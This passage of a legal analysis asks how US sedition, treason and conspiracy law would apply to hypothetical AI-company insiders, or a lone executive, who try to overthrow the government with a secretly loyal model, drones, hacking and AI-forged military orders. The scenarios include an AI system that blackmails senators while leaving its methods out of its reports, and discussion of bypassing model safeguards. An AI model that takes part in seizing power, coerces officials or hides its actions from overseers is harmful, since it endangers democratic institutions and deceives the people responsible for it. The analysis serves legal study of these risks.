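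The First Amendment does not protect an agreement to use force. In 1995 a New York jury convicted the cleric Omar Abdel-Rahman and nine others of a seditious conspiracy that included the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and plans to blow up bridges and tunnels in the city. Abdel-Rahman had not carried out any of the plots himself, and on appeal he argued that he was being punished for sermons. The court held in *United States v. Rahman* (1999) that § 2384 applies to speech only when it is an agreement to use force against the United States, and that a preacher can be convicted of a crime he commits by preaching. Prosecutors had evidence that he advised his followers about specific targets and told one of them, for instance, to find a way to inflict damage on the American army.

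An executive who never touches the controls could be guilty on the same basis. If an engineer asks whether to aim the drones at the Capitol and the executive says yes, the executive is agreeing to use force, not just expressing an opinion about government.

Prosecutors lost a large case at Fort Smith, Arkansas, in 1988, for reasons that had little to do with free speech. They charged ten white supremacists with plotting to overthrow the government and set up a white nation in the Pacific Northwest. The alleged plan included bombings and poisoning a public water supply, funded by about $4.1 million from robberies and counterfeiting. Much of the case rested on a former associate who was serving a twenty-year sentence and had testified in return for a shorter one. He also had two wives and had crowned himself "King of the Ozarks". The judge threw out the charge against one defendant for lack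 of evidence, and the jury acquitted the others after hearing 192 witnesses. Some jurors may also have sympathised with the defendants. The prosecutor later told a legal magazine that one juror had married a defendant.

Keppler blames the failure at Fort Smith on the witnesses rather than the statute, which seems right. In the worked case, if the evidence against the executive were mainly the word of one engineer with a plea deal, the defence would attack the engineer in much the same way, and prosecutors would need the company's records to back up the testimony.

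In 2010 prosecutors charged nine members of Hutaree, a Christian militia in Michigan, with seditious conspiracy, alleging that they planned to start a shootout with police, fall back to prepared positions and set off a wider uprising. Two years later the judge acquitted them of that charge without letting the jury decide it. She found evidence of vile talk, which the Constitution protects, but no evidence that the defendants had agreed to do anything in particular. She also found that the alleged plan was not sufficiently directed against the federal government, and Rozenshtein puts more weight on this reason. Either reason would have been enough for an acquittal, but Keppler's account suggests that the judge thought the missing agreement mattered more.

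If employees joke in a company chat about running the country once their model is good enough, they are in the same position as the Hutaree members. Their position changes once they agree to attack and start dividing up the work.

Conspirators need not settle every detail. At the Oath Keepers trials, the defence stressed that nobody had made a specific plan to enter the Capitol. Two former members who testified for the government knew of no such plan, but they described an implicit agreement to act. The jurors also saw messages in which the group's founder, Stewart Rhodes, wrote that its members would have to "fight our way out". Other evidence concerned firearms stored in a hotel across the river in Virginia, where Edward Vallejo waited with them. He messaged the group that he was standing by but never received the order to bring the weapons. The second jury still convicted him of seditious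 conspiracy, as Mehta recalls in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026).

Vallejo's conviction suggests that a jury might convict insiders who keep their drones in reserve, to use only if forged results and threats fail to bring the government down, because planning to use force if necessary still counts as planning to use force.

The juries also judged each defendant separately. The first jury convicted Rhodes and his deputy Kelly Meggs of seditious conspiracy but acquitted their three co-defendants, who had played smaller parts in the planning, of that charge. In the Proud Boys case, the jury convicted four leaders of it but acquitted Dominic Pezzola, although he had broken the window through which rioters first entered the building. An engineer who did much of the work might similarly escape this charge if prosecutors could not prove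 that the engineer had agreed to the work's purpose.

### Is it seditious to build powerful AI?

There is a good argument that no court would convict AI companies of sedition for openly trying to build systems more capable than people, even though such a system might be able to overthrow a government. Their public statements about this goal are protected speech, because nobody knows when such systems will arrive and talk of an indefinite future does not incite imminent lawbreaking. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court protected an antiwar protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later". Prosecutors would also find it hard to prove a conspiracy. The Supreme Court said in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) that they may not do so by piling inference upon inference, and it would take several inferences to conclude that a company building a powerful system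 was plotting a coup with it.

A company that merely builds powerful AI is not committing seditious conspiracy. § 2384 requires an agreement to use force against the government, and the company's staff have agreed only to make a product. Knowing that someone might misuse the product does not amount to joining a plan to misuse it.

The argument is much weaker for insiders who have such a plan. The imminence rule limits when the state can punish advocacy, but it does not protect people who agree to commit a crime, even one they plan to carry out in three years. Prosecutors would also not need a chain of inferences if they had a message in which the executive proposed the attack and two replies accepting it. In *Direct Sales*, a company had sold a doctor far more morphine than any lawful practice could use. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conspiracy conviction because the sales showed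 that it knew about the doctor's illegal trade and meant to further it. The case would be little help to a company that knowingly supplied plotters with a model adapted to their attack.

Prosecutors could also use a defendant's public statements as evidence. Rhodes had published open letters urging President Trump to use the armed forces to stay in office, and prosecutors used his words to prove his intent. Mehta rejected the objection that this punished political speech, because the charge was conspiracy. An executive's old interviews about democracy becoming obsolete would not be crimes, but a jury might hear them as evidence of intent.

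### The record before and after January 6

Prosecutors have used § 2384 in bursts. They brought many cases against people who resisted the draft in the First World War, and in 1954 they charged seventeen Puerto Rican nationalists over a campaign that included the shooting in the House. Four pleaded guilty and a jury convicted the other thirteen.

In *Seditious Conspiracy Charges in the American Terrorism Study (ATS)*, Ratcliff (2022) counted 78 defendants in 11 cases from 1980 to the start of 2022, using a University of Arkansas database of federal terrorism prosecutions. Courts convicted 68% of the defendants of at least one crime, but only 47%, or about 37 people, of seditious conspiracy. The average sentence was about 17 years, close to the maximum, though one defendant received only probation. About two-thirds of the defendants went to trial, whereas about 90% of people facing ordinary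 federal charges plead guilty.

Convictions were more likely when the defendants followed a foreign ideology than when they belonged to a domestic movement. The numbers are small, and a few large trials account for much of the difference. Still, Ratcliff notes earlier research suggesting that prosecutors win less often when they attach a political label to a defendant, and that they have little reason to do so if a murder or weapons charge would bring an adequate sentence.

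The January 6 prosecutions initially went much better for the government. By Keppler's count, prosecutors charged 18 people with seditious conspiracy. Juries convicted ten and acquitted four, and the other four pleaded guilty. That is a 78% conviction rate on this charge, compared with 47% in the Arkansas figures.

Sentences varied widely. Mehta gave Rhodes 18 years and Meggs 12, while the four Oath Keepers in the second trial, whom prosecutors had described as foot soldiers, received between three and four and a half years. Enrique Tarrio, the Proud Boys' chairman, received 22 years, the longest term in any Capitol riot case, according to ABC News' *Judge tosses remnants of Proud Boys seditious conspiracy case* (2026). That is more than § 2384 allows, but Kelly was sentencing him on several counts, and the federal guidelines recommend longer terms for crimes connected with terrorism. Neither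 Rhodes nor Tarrio had entered the Capitol. An executive who directed an attack from a distance could therefore expect a sentence near the top of the range, while an engineer with a minor role could expect a much shorter one.

### How the convictions came undone

On January 20, 2025, President Trump pardoned almost everyone convicted over the Capitol attack, including Tarrio. He instead commuted the sentences of 14 named people to time served. They included Rhodes, the other Oath Keepers from the two trials, and the remaining Proud Boys leaders. A commutation ends the punishment but leaves the conviction in place, so these defendants continued their appeals after their release.

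In April 2026, before any of them had filed an opening brief, the Justice Department asked the appeals court in Washington to vacate, or void, the convictions. The court agreed on May 21, saying only that this was "just under the circumstances". The department then asked the two trial judges to dismiss the charges permanently. Tarrio's case had ended separately in 2025, when a court vacated his conviction and dismissed the charges at the department's request, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

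Judge Kelly dismissed the Proud Boys case on July 10. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum* (2026), he explained that refusing to dismiss it would achieve nothing, because he could not revive the convictions or make the government hold another trial. He added that nobody should mistake his order for agreement.

Mehta first demanded reasons for dropping the case. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2026), prosecutors replied that a retrial would harass defendants who could receive no further punishment, that the president's proclamation required dismissal, and that two public trials had already satisfied the public interest. Mehta found these reasons unconvincing. He pointed out that the proclamation had deliberately left these defendants' convictions in place and that the government had not said what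 had changed. But a judge may not refuse to dismiss a case because he disagrees with the prosecutors' decision to drop it, so Mehta dismissed it on August 4. ABC News' *Judge criticizes the Justice Department* (2026) quotes a lawyer for Rhodes who was disappointed by the ruling's tone.

None of the ten jury convictions for seditious conspiracy still stands, but at least two of the guilty pleas do, those of Joshua James and Brian Ulrich. Both men helped the prosecution, and Mehta remarked that it was unfair to leave their convictions in place while removing those of the people who had gone to trial.

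If insiders allied with a president are convicted, prosecutors who answer to that president can therefore have the convictions erased without a pardon, as long as the appeals are still open. The trial judge can object but has almost no power to prevent it.

### What later courts can still use

A vacated conviction has no legal force against the person convicted. The Justice Department described the Oath Keepers' case as returning, procedurally, to where it stood just after the indictment. The verdicts had never set a precedent, because a jury decides only the case before it.

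The appeals court set aside the judgments without finding any legal error, and the government did not claim that the seditious conspiracy charges were defective or that the evidence was too weak. A later judge can therefore still follow the reasoning in Kelly's and Mehta's 2022 written rulings on what it means to hinder a law, or on why prosecutors need not name a target. Mehta cited his own 2022 ruling in the order that ended the case.

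The rulings never bound other judges, though, because they came from a federal trial court. An appeals court could have made them binding in Washington, but the dismissals removed that chance. The insiders' lawyers could argue every point again and truthfully say that no appeals court has approved the January 6 reading of the statute. *Baldwin* still binds every federal court. *Rodriguez* and *Rahman* bind the courts in their own regions, and judges in Washington would probably find them persuasive.

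### Three insiders and an agreement

In the worked case, seditious conspiracy fits better than treason or insurrection. The three insiders have agreed to take control of the federal government, a more ambitious aim than the one prosecutors alleged after January 6, which was to stop the transfer of power and oppose the government's authority. Prosecutors would not need to produce two witnesses to the same act, define "uprising" or prove that an attack had begun.

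The defence would focus on what each person had agreed to. Suppose one engineer agreed to the hidden loyalty, the break-ins and the false election records, but learned about the drones only from the news. That engineer may be guilty of several other crimes, but did not agree to use force. The executive and the second engineer could still be convicted, since a conspiracy needs only two people.

If neither engineer knew about the drones, nobody agreed with the executive to use them, and the charge fails just as it does against an executive who acts alone. It also fails if the only person who said yes was secretly working for the FBI, because courts do not count an agreement with a government agent who is pretending to join. Investigators with an informant in the company would therefore have to wait until two real plotters had agreed before this charge could apply.

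Records would help the prosecution more than in most earlier cases. Rhodes told his followers to delete their messages, but enough survived to convict him. Engineers could delete their messages too, but they would also have to remove access logs, records of training runs and the instructions they gave the drones from systems that other employees maintain.

This charge requires force. The version of the law that Congress passed in 1871 covered people who hindered a federal law by "force, intimidation, or threat", but only "force" remains in § 2384. If the insiders never agreed to use drones and planned to rely instead on the hidden loyalty, the break-ins and threats to officials, prosecutors would have to persuade a court that an intrusion into a computer network can itself be force.

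## Does an attack through computers or drones count as force?

Treason, insurrection and seditious conspiracy all depend on force or something close to it. If a court decides that a plot involved no force, prosecutors will probably lose all three charges and have to rely on others, such as fraud and hacking.

No court has decided whether an attack through a computer is force for any of these crimes. Prosecutors almost never charged seditious conspiracy for long periods, as Keppler notes, so judges have had few chances to define force, and the best-known cases involved guns, bombs and crowds. Judge Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia came closest in the Proud Boys case, *United States v. Nordean* (2022). He wrote that proof of any seditious conspiracy will include force, or a plan to use it, "against people or property". He also accepted that juries may face hard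 questions about force in borderline cases.

Firing on the Capitol with a drone is clearly force. A missile crew uses force even when its target is hundreds of miles away, and so does an engineer in a California office who flies an explosive drone through a distant window. The difficult cases are drones that never fire and attacks that use only software.

### Larson's analogy test

Larson proposes judging whether a cyberattack is treason by comparing it with a physical equivalent. If the physical act would be treason, the cyber version probably is too, but using a computer does not make an act treason when its physical equivalent would not be.

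Larson thinks three attacks would easily count as levying war: hacking into the Pentagon and launching a nuclear missile at Washington, taking over an aircraft's computer and flying the plane into the White House, and causing an electrical surge that leaves the nation's power grid unusable. All three use force directly against the government to incapacitate it, and he sees no reason why it should matter that the force is electronic.

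Stealing an organisation's documents over the internet is more like a burglary, and he points out that nobody thought the Watergate burglars were traitors. On this test, neither stealing documents this way nor altering a voting machine is an act of war.

The result of this test depends on which physical act the attack is compared to. If the insiders wipe a federal department's central computers, a prosecutor will compare it to burning the building down, and the defence will compare it to shredding files. Larson partly supports the prosecutor's comparison. He imagines a hacker who destroys Wal-Mart's central computers and all its data, and compares that to burning down the company's headquarters. He says this would not be treason because Wal-Mart is not part of the government. The same attack on a government department might therefore be levying war, although Larson does not say so.

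This proposal comes from a law professor, so it does not bind judges, and it concerns treason. But it should apply at least as well to § 2384, because that section expressly mentions force and requires only a plan to use it.

### Poison, bleach and "physical force"

The Supreme Court has discussed force at length in a different setting, cases about federal gun laws. Several of these laws apply only if another crime involved the "use of physical force", so defendants often argue that a person could commit that crime without using physical force.

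In *United States v. Castleman* (2014), the Supreme Court held that nobody can cause bodily injury without applying force, and that force can work indirectly, through a poison, a disease or a laser beam. The case concerned a law that bars people convicted of minor domestic violence offences from owning guns. A lower court had reasoned that someone can injure a victim without force, for example by tricking them into drinking poison. The Supreme Court replied that sprinkling poison into a drink takes no strength, but the poisoner still uses force by using the poison as a device to cause physical harm.

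In *Stokeling v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a law that requires "violent force", meaning force capable of causing pain or injury. It held that the force needed to overcome a robbery victim's resistance is enough, even if the victim is feeble and the resistance slight.

The most recent of these decisions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Delligatti v. United States* (2025). Salvatore Delligatti had given gang members a loaded revolver to kill a suspected police informant. He argued that murder does not always involve force, because a parent can commit it in New York by letting a child starve. Seven of the nine justices disagreed, holding that anyone who knowingly or intentionally causes injury or death uses physical force, even by failing to act. In the court's example, a mother who purposely lets her child drink bleach uses the bleach's poisonous properties.

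These rulings would make it hard for the insiders to argue that typing a command cannot be force. An engineer who remotely switches off a hospital ventilator, knowing that the patient will die, is in much the same position as the poisoner. *Delligatti* might even cover an insider who does nothing, such as an executive who deliberately lets a federal building's safety system fail so that the people inside suffocate, if the company has a legal duty to keep the system running.

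The rulings are less useful when nobody is hurt, because all three tie force to bodily harm or to a victim's physical resistance. They also interpret particular statutes. In *Castleman* the court accepted a lower degree of force because the law was about domestic violence, and in *Delligatti* it relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "crime of violence", which does not appear in § 2384. A judge could accept that poisoning one official is force and still hold that it is not war.

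The wording of the gun law in *Delligatti* helps the defence, because it covers the "use, attempted use, or threatened use" of force. Congress evidently regarded threatening force as different from using it, and § 2384 does not mention threats.

### Force against the government

Even obvious violence falls outside the sedition statute unless the plotters direct it at the government. In *Baldwin v. Franks* (1887), which concerned Chinese labourers driven out of a Californian town, Chief Justice Waite wrote that the statute "implies force against the government as a government" and that the force must resist "some positive assertion of authority". He explained that the mob would have committed the crime if federal officers had come to protect the labourers and the mob had planned to fight them off.

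Judge Baker (1920), in *Haywood v. United States*, went further when he rejected the sedition charge against leaders of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. He reasoned that if workers were guilty of sedition for forcibly shutting down a paper mill because it supplies the Government Printing Office, loggers who stopped timber from reaching the mill could be guilty too, and he saw no point along the supply chain where liability would end. He concluded that sedition requires force against a person who has authority to execute a federal law and is "immediately engaged" in doing so.

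Modern judges have not taken this literally. If they did, it would exclude an attack on an unattended government server. In the Oath Keepers ruling, Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia thought the earlier case was better read as distinguishing government officials and employees from private parties. Kelly's phrase "people or property" is broader and could include the server.

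The distinction between public and private targets is harder to apply to a cyberattack than it was to the union. Federal agencies depend on commercial data centres, telephone networks and power companies. If the insiders destroy a commercial data centre so that a department loses its email, their target is very like the paper mill in Baker's example. Prosecutors would have to prove more than an intent to hurt the government, because Baker assumed that his imaginary mill workers knew about the contract and wanted to stop the paper from arriving.

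Prosecutors have an answer to this. Both judges were interpreting the parts of the statute about opposing the government's authority or hindering its laws, and Waite noted that nobody could accuse Baldwin of trying to overthrow the government, which is what the insiders in the worked case are trying to do. A court could reasonably hold that people who destroy a private data centre as part of a plan to bring down the government are using force against the government. But no court has said so, and the prosecution's case would be much safer if the insiders' plan included at least one attack on federal officials or buildings.

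### "Administrative force" and fair warning

An article in the *Manitoba Law Journal*, a Canadian law review, argues for a wider notion of force that includes "administrative force". The idea is appealing because a modern state does most of its work through logins, payments, personnel records and orders with the right signature. An engineer who takes over every Treasury account, like soldiers who occupy the building, stops officials from working and lets somebody else give the instructions. If the law exists to protect the government's control over its own operations, it seems arbitrary to punish the soldiers for sedition and the engineer only for hacking.

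American courts would be reluctant to accept this. They read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly, so that people have fair warning of what can send them to prison. In *Baldwin*, Waite refused to extend doubtful words in a neighbouring section "beyond their natural meaning". Baker wrote that Congress has a duty to make crimes "unmistakably clear", and that courts should not enlarge the sedition section by interpretation.

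The wording of § 2384 is a further obstacle. It applies to people who conspire "by force" to hinder a federal law or to seize federal property. If hindering a law or taking control of property were itself force, the words "by force" would add nothing. Congress could also have written a broader offence, as it did in a neighbouring conspiracy statute, 18 U.S.C. § 372, which protects federal officers against "force, intimidation, or threat".

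A criminal statute can also be read too narrowly. Mehta quoted *Lamar v. United States*, a 1916 decision in which the Supreme Court warned judges not to narrow a criminal statute until its plain terms lose their effect. Kelly rejected the argument that "force" is unconstitutionally vague, reasoning that a law is not vague merely because juries will sometimes find it hard to apply. Mehta used dictionaries published between 1828 and 1867 to help settle the meaning of "execution", another word in § 2384. A judge who interpreted "force" in the same way would start with examples from that period, such as muskets and mobs, but nobody would conclude that the statute excludes later weapons such as machine guns.

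These points support treating a hijacked missile as force, but they offer much less support for treating a stolen password that way. Whatever the merits of administrative force as a proposal for reform, a US court would probably decline to read it into § 2384 and leave it to Congress to add.

### Drones that surround officials without firing

Each variant below changes the attack in the worked case. The predictions are mainly about seditious conspiracy, because insurrection has no settled definition. They assume that all three insiders agreed to the plan.

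Suppose forty armed drones surround the Capitol while Congress is sitting. The executive announces that nobody may leave until the president resigns, but the drones never fire. Most people would call the nearest equivalent, forty gunmen at the doors, force. Treason law supports this view. Marshall accepted an appearance of force from a group in a position to fight, and one early treason case treated intimidation by numbers as an alternative to actual force.

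The defence would reply that the insiders only made a threat, which § 2384 does not mention. The answer would depend on what they had agreed. If they had agreed that the drones would fire on anyone who broke through, they planned to use force if necessary, as Edward Vallejo did when he waited in Virginia with the Oath Keepers' rifles. A court would very probably count this as force.

If the insiders had agreed that the drones would never fire, or had left them unloaded, the operation was a bluff. Prosecutors could still argue that the drones physically confined the people inside, but they would have roughly even odds of winning. They would have good reason to add a charge under § 372, which covers intimidation.

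### A power cut that kills

In the next variant, the insiders break into the control systems of the power company that serves Washington and cut off the electricity. Federal offices lose power, a hospital's backup generators fail and several patients die.

The deaths make this look like force, but *Delligatti* covers only people who cause harm knowingly or intentionally. Prosecutors can rely on *Delligatti* if the engineers' messages show that they expected patients to die. If the engineers believed that the generators would work, the prosecutors' best alternative argument would be physical damage. A surge that burns out transformers is like blowing up a substation, which is close to Larson's example. The argument is weaker for a command that opens some switches and that the company can reverse in an hour, because that is more like a trespasser turning off the lights.

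The target is also a problem for prosecutors, because the patients were not officials and the power company is probably private. Under *Baldwin* and *Haywood*, the insiders could admit to killing people but deny using force against the government. Prosecutors would have to prove that the blackout was meant to stop the government from functioning, for instance with a plan that timed it for when the executive would claim power.

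With that evidence, and with either foreseen deaths or wrecked equipment, a court would probably find that the attack counted as force against the government. This prediction warrants no more than moderate confidence, because prosecutors would have to combine gun-law rulings with a nineteenth-century rule about targets, which no court has done. If the blackout was brief and reversible and the deaths were unforeseen, the charge would probably fail, though the insiders might still face homicide charges.

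### Government accounts silently locked

Suppose instead that the insiders take control of the accounts of every senior official at the Treasury and the Defense Department. The officials' passwords no longer work, but nobody is hurt and nothing is broken.

This is the purest example of administrative force, and it could do more to transfer power than forty drones. Its physical equivalent is changing the locks on an office overnight, which is unlawful but not ordinarily called violence, let alone war. *Castleman*, *Stokeling* and *Delligatti* do not help establish force here, because there is no injury and no resistance to overcome. The insiders have hindered the execution of federal laws and seized control of federal property, but by stealth.

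A court would therefore very probably hold that locking the accounts is not force, as long as the attack has no physical effects. It would be less likely to do so if the attack also locked the doors of a building with guards inside or made the computers destroy themselves, and less likely still if the insiders shut down an emergency dispatch system knowing that people would die. The charge could also succeed if the insiders had agreed to hold the drones in reserve.

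### Forged orders that move real soldiers

In the last variant, an AI system imitates the defense secretary's voice and forges a written order. An army battalion follows the order, drives to the Capitol and detains the leaders of Congress at gunpoint. The soldiers think they are stopping a terrorist plot.

Armed soldiers detaining lawmakers is force by any definition, and it is directed at the government. The insiders would have only a weak argument that the force was not theirs. In *Castleman* the court held that people use force when they make it their instrument, directly or indirectly. Section 2384 requires only that conspirators agree to overthrow the government by force, and the insiders agreed that soldiers would supply it. A court would very probably find the force element met, and this conclusion is about as certain as the one for drones with orders to fire.

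A treason charge is less certain to succeed. This variant involves the assemblage of men that an attack by machines lacks, but Marshall required the men to have a treasonable purpose, and these soldiers believe they are defending the country. A court might rely instead on the purpose of those who sent them, but there is no precedent for this, and a judge who reads the treason clause strictly could easily refuse.

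Insiders can also use forged orders to send soldiers away. If they send the guards at the Capitol home with a forged order, and the executive then walks in with forged papers and takes charge, a court would probably find that they used deceit but not force. The result changes if the order was meant to clear the way for the drones, because it is then part of a plan to use force.

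## Can an insider be guilty when AI systems do the acts?

In the second version of the worked case, a single executive wants to overthrow the government and AI systems do all the work. Criminal law has long dealt with people who get others to act for them, so the executive would still be guilty of most of the resulting crimes, with conspiracy the main exception.

### Why an executive cannot conspire with a machine

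Seditious conspiracy requires "two or more persons". In federal statutes, "person" normally includes companies as well as humans (1 U.S.C. § 1), but Congress has never extended the word to AI systems. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision, lack legal personhood even though they can do things that would be crimes if a human did them. AI safety laws in California and New York likewise refer to model conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

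No court appears to have ruled on an alleged conspiracy between a person and an AI system. In the closest cases, the defendant's alleged partner either only pretended to agree or was an entity that existed only on paper.

Julian Sears, a Georgia sheriff, took $250 a week to protect an illegal still in a scheme with Dorsey Davis, who was working for federal agents. In *Sears v. United States* (1965), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that Sears could not conspire with Davis alone, because "it takes two to conspire" and Davis secretly meant the plan to fail. Judges still explain this rule to juries with model instructions such as the Ninth Circuit's *11.7 Conspiracy—Sears Charge* (2019).

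An obedient AI system differs from Davis because it is not working against the executive. The second case, the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Gary S. Stevens* (1990), is closer. Stevens owned four Florida companies and was the only person who acted for them on a Navy contract. He claimed payment under the contract for work that nobody had done. The jurors asked whether a man could conspire with a company when he was its only agent. The trial judge told them he could, and they convicted him of conspiracy. The appeals court reversed that conviction because no other human had taken part.

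The judges reasoned that the law punishes conspiracy separately because people who act together are more likely to succeed, less likely to back out and able to carry out more complex crimes. The Eleventh Circuit traced this added danger to "the creative interaction of two autonomous minds", which is missing when one man acts through a company.

A prosecutor could turn this reasoning against the executive. AI agents can improve a plan, carry out its most complex parts and keep going when a human accomplice might lose their nerve, so they create much of the danger that Stevens's companies did not. That is a good argument for Congress to change the law, but it would probably fail in court because the judges refused to count even a company, which is a legal person unlike an AI agent, as a second conspirator.

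The two-person rule therefore bars charges of seditious conspiracy, general conspiracy under § 371 and conspiracy against federal officers under § 372. Prosecutors could still charge insurrection, although that crime has no settled definition, and treason, if a court does not insist on an assemblage of men. They could also charge any ordinary crime that one person can commit, such as murder, destroying federal property or hacking. Stevens's convictions for false claims, false statements and bank fraud stood. An executive whose drones killed a federal officer could face life in prison or the death penalty.

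Ordering an AI system to attack is not criminal solicitation either, because 18 U.S.C. § 373 covers only urging or commanding "another person" to commit a violent felony.

*Sears* is also a warning to an executive who believes they are acting alone. The sheriff never met the men behind the still, but he knew that Davis had partners. The Fifth Circuit held that this knowledge was enough to connect him to a conspiracy with them, even though his only link to them was an informer who could not be a conspirator himself.

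An AI system could be a link of the same kind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes agents that hire people through online labour platforms, including RentAHuman, which exists for that purpose. Suppose the executive's system recruits a drone mechanic, explains what the drones are for and tells the executive that a helper has joined. If the executive carries on, two people are knowingly working on the same plot, and a court could find a conspiracy even though neither knows the other's name. If the executive never learns of the mechanic, there is probably no agreement.

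### Acts done through someone or something else

For crimes other than conspiracy, prosecutors can treat the AI system as a tool. A person who sends an explosive drone into a building has attacked the building, whether they steered it by hand or gave the autopilot an address. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, likewise says that using AI to help commit a crime leaves the analysis of the user's guilt essentially unchanged.

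An innocent agent is someone who carries out a criminal act without a guilty mind, and the law treats the person who caused the act as the offender. This rule answers an objection the executive's lawyers might raise, that a system which chooses its own route, writes its own code and hires its own helpers is no longer a tool. Krook illustrates the rule with the English case of Saunders and Archer, from the 1570s. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed the rest to their child, who died. She had committed no crime, and Saunders was guilty of murder.

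Federal law has its own version of the rule in 18 U.S.C. § 2(b) (*§ 2. Principals*), which applies to anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if that person "or another" did it directly. The offender faces the same punishment as someone who committed the crime personally. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2472 Statutory History*, Congress added the provision in 1948 to remove all doubt about people who act through "an innocent agent or instrumentality", and "instrumentality" is a natural word for a machine.

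The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) explains that under § 2(b), prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to bring about the act and had the state of mind the underlying crime requires. The intermediary's state of mind is irrelevant. In one case, a man arranged for a motor vehicle office to issue a fraudulent driving licence, and the appeals court held that it didn't matter whether the clerk was corrupt or innocent.

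Some judges have described § 2(b) as covering a defendant who causes another *person* to act. The defence could argue that § 2(b) does not apply because an AI system is not a person. This argument would help the executive very little, because if the system is not enough like a person to be an innocent agent, it is a tool, and the executive committed the crime directly.

Section 2(b) also applies when an executive acts through a mix of AI systems and people. If an AI system hires drivers to deliver sealed containers and the drivers don't know that the containers hold armed drones, the drivers are innocent agents and the executive is responsible for the delivery. The same is true of soldiers who detain members of Congress because they believe a forged order. Because the provision covers acts that would be an offence if "another" did them, it can also apply to crimes that only an official can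 commit, so an executive who tricks an official into committing one can be guilty without holding office.

Section 2(b) makes the executive responsible for what the AI system does, but it cannot supply the second person whose agreement a conspiracy requires.

### When the system goes further than the executive asked

Suppose the executive orders an attack on an empty wing of the Capitol and the drones kill a guard. The executive's guilt depends on their state of mind. They act with purpose if they want the guard dead, with knowledge if they are practically certain that the guard will die, and recklessly if they are aware of a serious risk and take it anyway. Courts treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation.

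An executive who tells an AI system to win a senator's support, and only later learns that it used blackmail, did not wilfully cause the blackmail. The result would probably be different if the system had blackmailed two other senators the week before and the executive had then written, "Same again, but leave the methods out of your reports." That would be close to a textbook case of wilful blindness. A broad order such as "use any means necessary" falls between these two cases, and a jury would have to decide which means the executive had in mind.

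An executive is easier to convict of crimes they didn't order if a human accomplice commits them than if an AI system does. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), each conspirator is liable for the reasonably foreseeable crimes that the others commit to advance the plan. If an engineer who has joined the plot bribes a guard to let the drones through, the executive is probably guilty of bribery too, even if nobody had discussed it. *Pinkerton* does not apply to a lone executive whose AI system offers the same bribe, because there is no conspiracy. Prosecutors would have to prove that the executive intended the system to pay a bribe or knew it would.

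English law once had a broader rule. Krook relies on a 1985 decision, *Chan Wing-siu*, to argue that a user would be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possibility. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent. The difficulty is an old one. In the poisoned apple case, the judges held that Archer, who had advised Saunders on killing his wife, was not an accessory to the death of the child.

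Federal courts accept extreme recklessness about human life as a sufficient state of mind for murder, so prosecutors would not need to prove that the executive wanted the guard to die. Just Security compares AI developers with Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. The dogs had been involved in about 30 earlier incidents, and several people had told Knoller to muzzle or train them. The California Supreme Court held in 2007 that a person can commit murder without intending to kill if they know that their conduct endangers someone's life. An executive who launched drones after reading test reports of them firing on people outside the target area would be in a similar position.

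Prosecutors have had much less success against companies whose ordinary products killed people. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people, although prosecutors alleged that its executives knew of the defect. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver instead. These cases would do little to help the executive's defense, because some risk is acceptable in a lawful and useful business like selling cars, but no jury would weigh the benefits of sending armed drones to the Capitol against the harm.

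### The responsibility gap

If an AI system commits a crime that nobody intended or foresaw, there may be nobody to convict. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Krook tests the idea on five scenarios, including one where a user asks an agent to make money and finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme. Each scenario has four possible culprits: the user, the AI agent, the developer and any human the agent hired. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook finds clear liability in only one, where a user deliberately orders a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in nine there is no liability.

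These figures make the gap look wider than it is. Five of the 20 outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable under present law, and several others concern people who did nothing blameworthy. The executive in the worked case is the one clearly guilty user. The gap matters mainly when the executive's systems commit additional crimes on their own, or when an executive falsely claims to have asked for something lawful. Prosecutors would rebut that claim with the executive's instructions to the systems and the model's training records.

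Krook rejects punishing AI systems because a user could open a new chat and repeat the crime, while punishing a whole model would affect every copy that had done nothing wrong. Krook instead proposes a new offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards, along with strict liability for users, people hired by AI agents, and developers. Users and people hired by agents would be strictly liable for commonly known risks, much as the keeper of a dangerous animal is under English law. Developers would be strictly liable when their systems create large-scale dangers to society.

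Krook acknowledges several difficulties. The animal rule works only if the keeper knows of the danger, so the gap would remain when a system misbehaves for the first time. The new offence could make criminals of researchers who bypass safeguards to find weaknesses. After more than twenty years of research on such attacks, developers still cannot prevent every bypass, so a company could be convicted despite taking every known precaution.

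American courts would also be reluctant to read such a serious crime as a strict liability offence. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to read a gun law that way, partly because it carried up to ten years in prison. Congress can override the presumption against strict liability with clear wording, but a strict liability offence with a sentence fit for a coup would punish a careless developer as severely as someone who meant to seize power.

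The proposed offence of bypassing safeguards would also need careful drafting to catch insiders. An outsider has to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, but the executive can order the company to train a version without them and claim that a model's owner is entitled to do so.

### Attempt by one person

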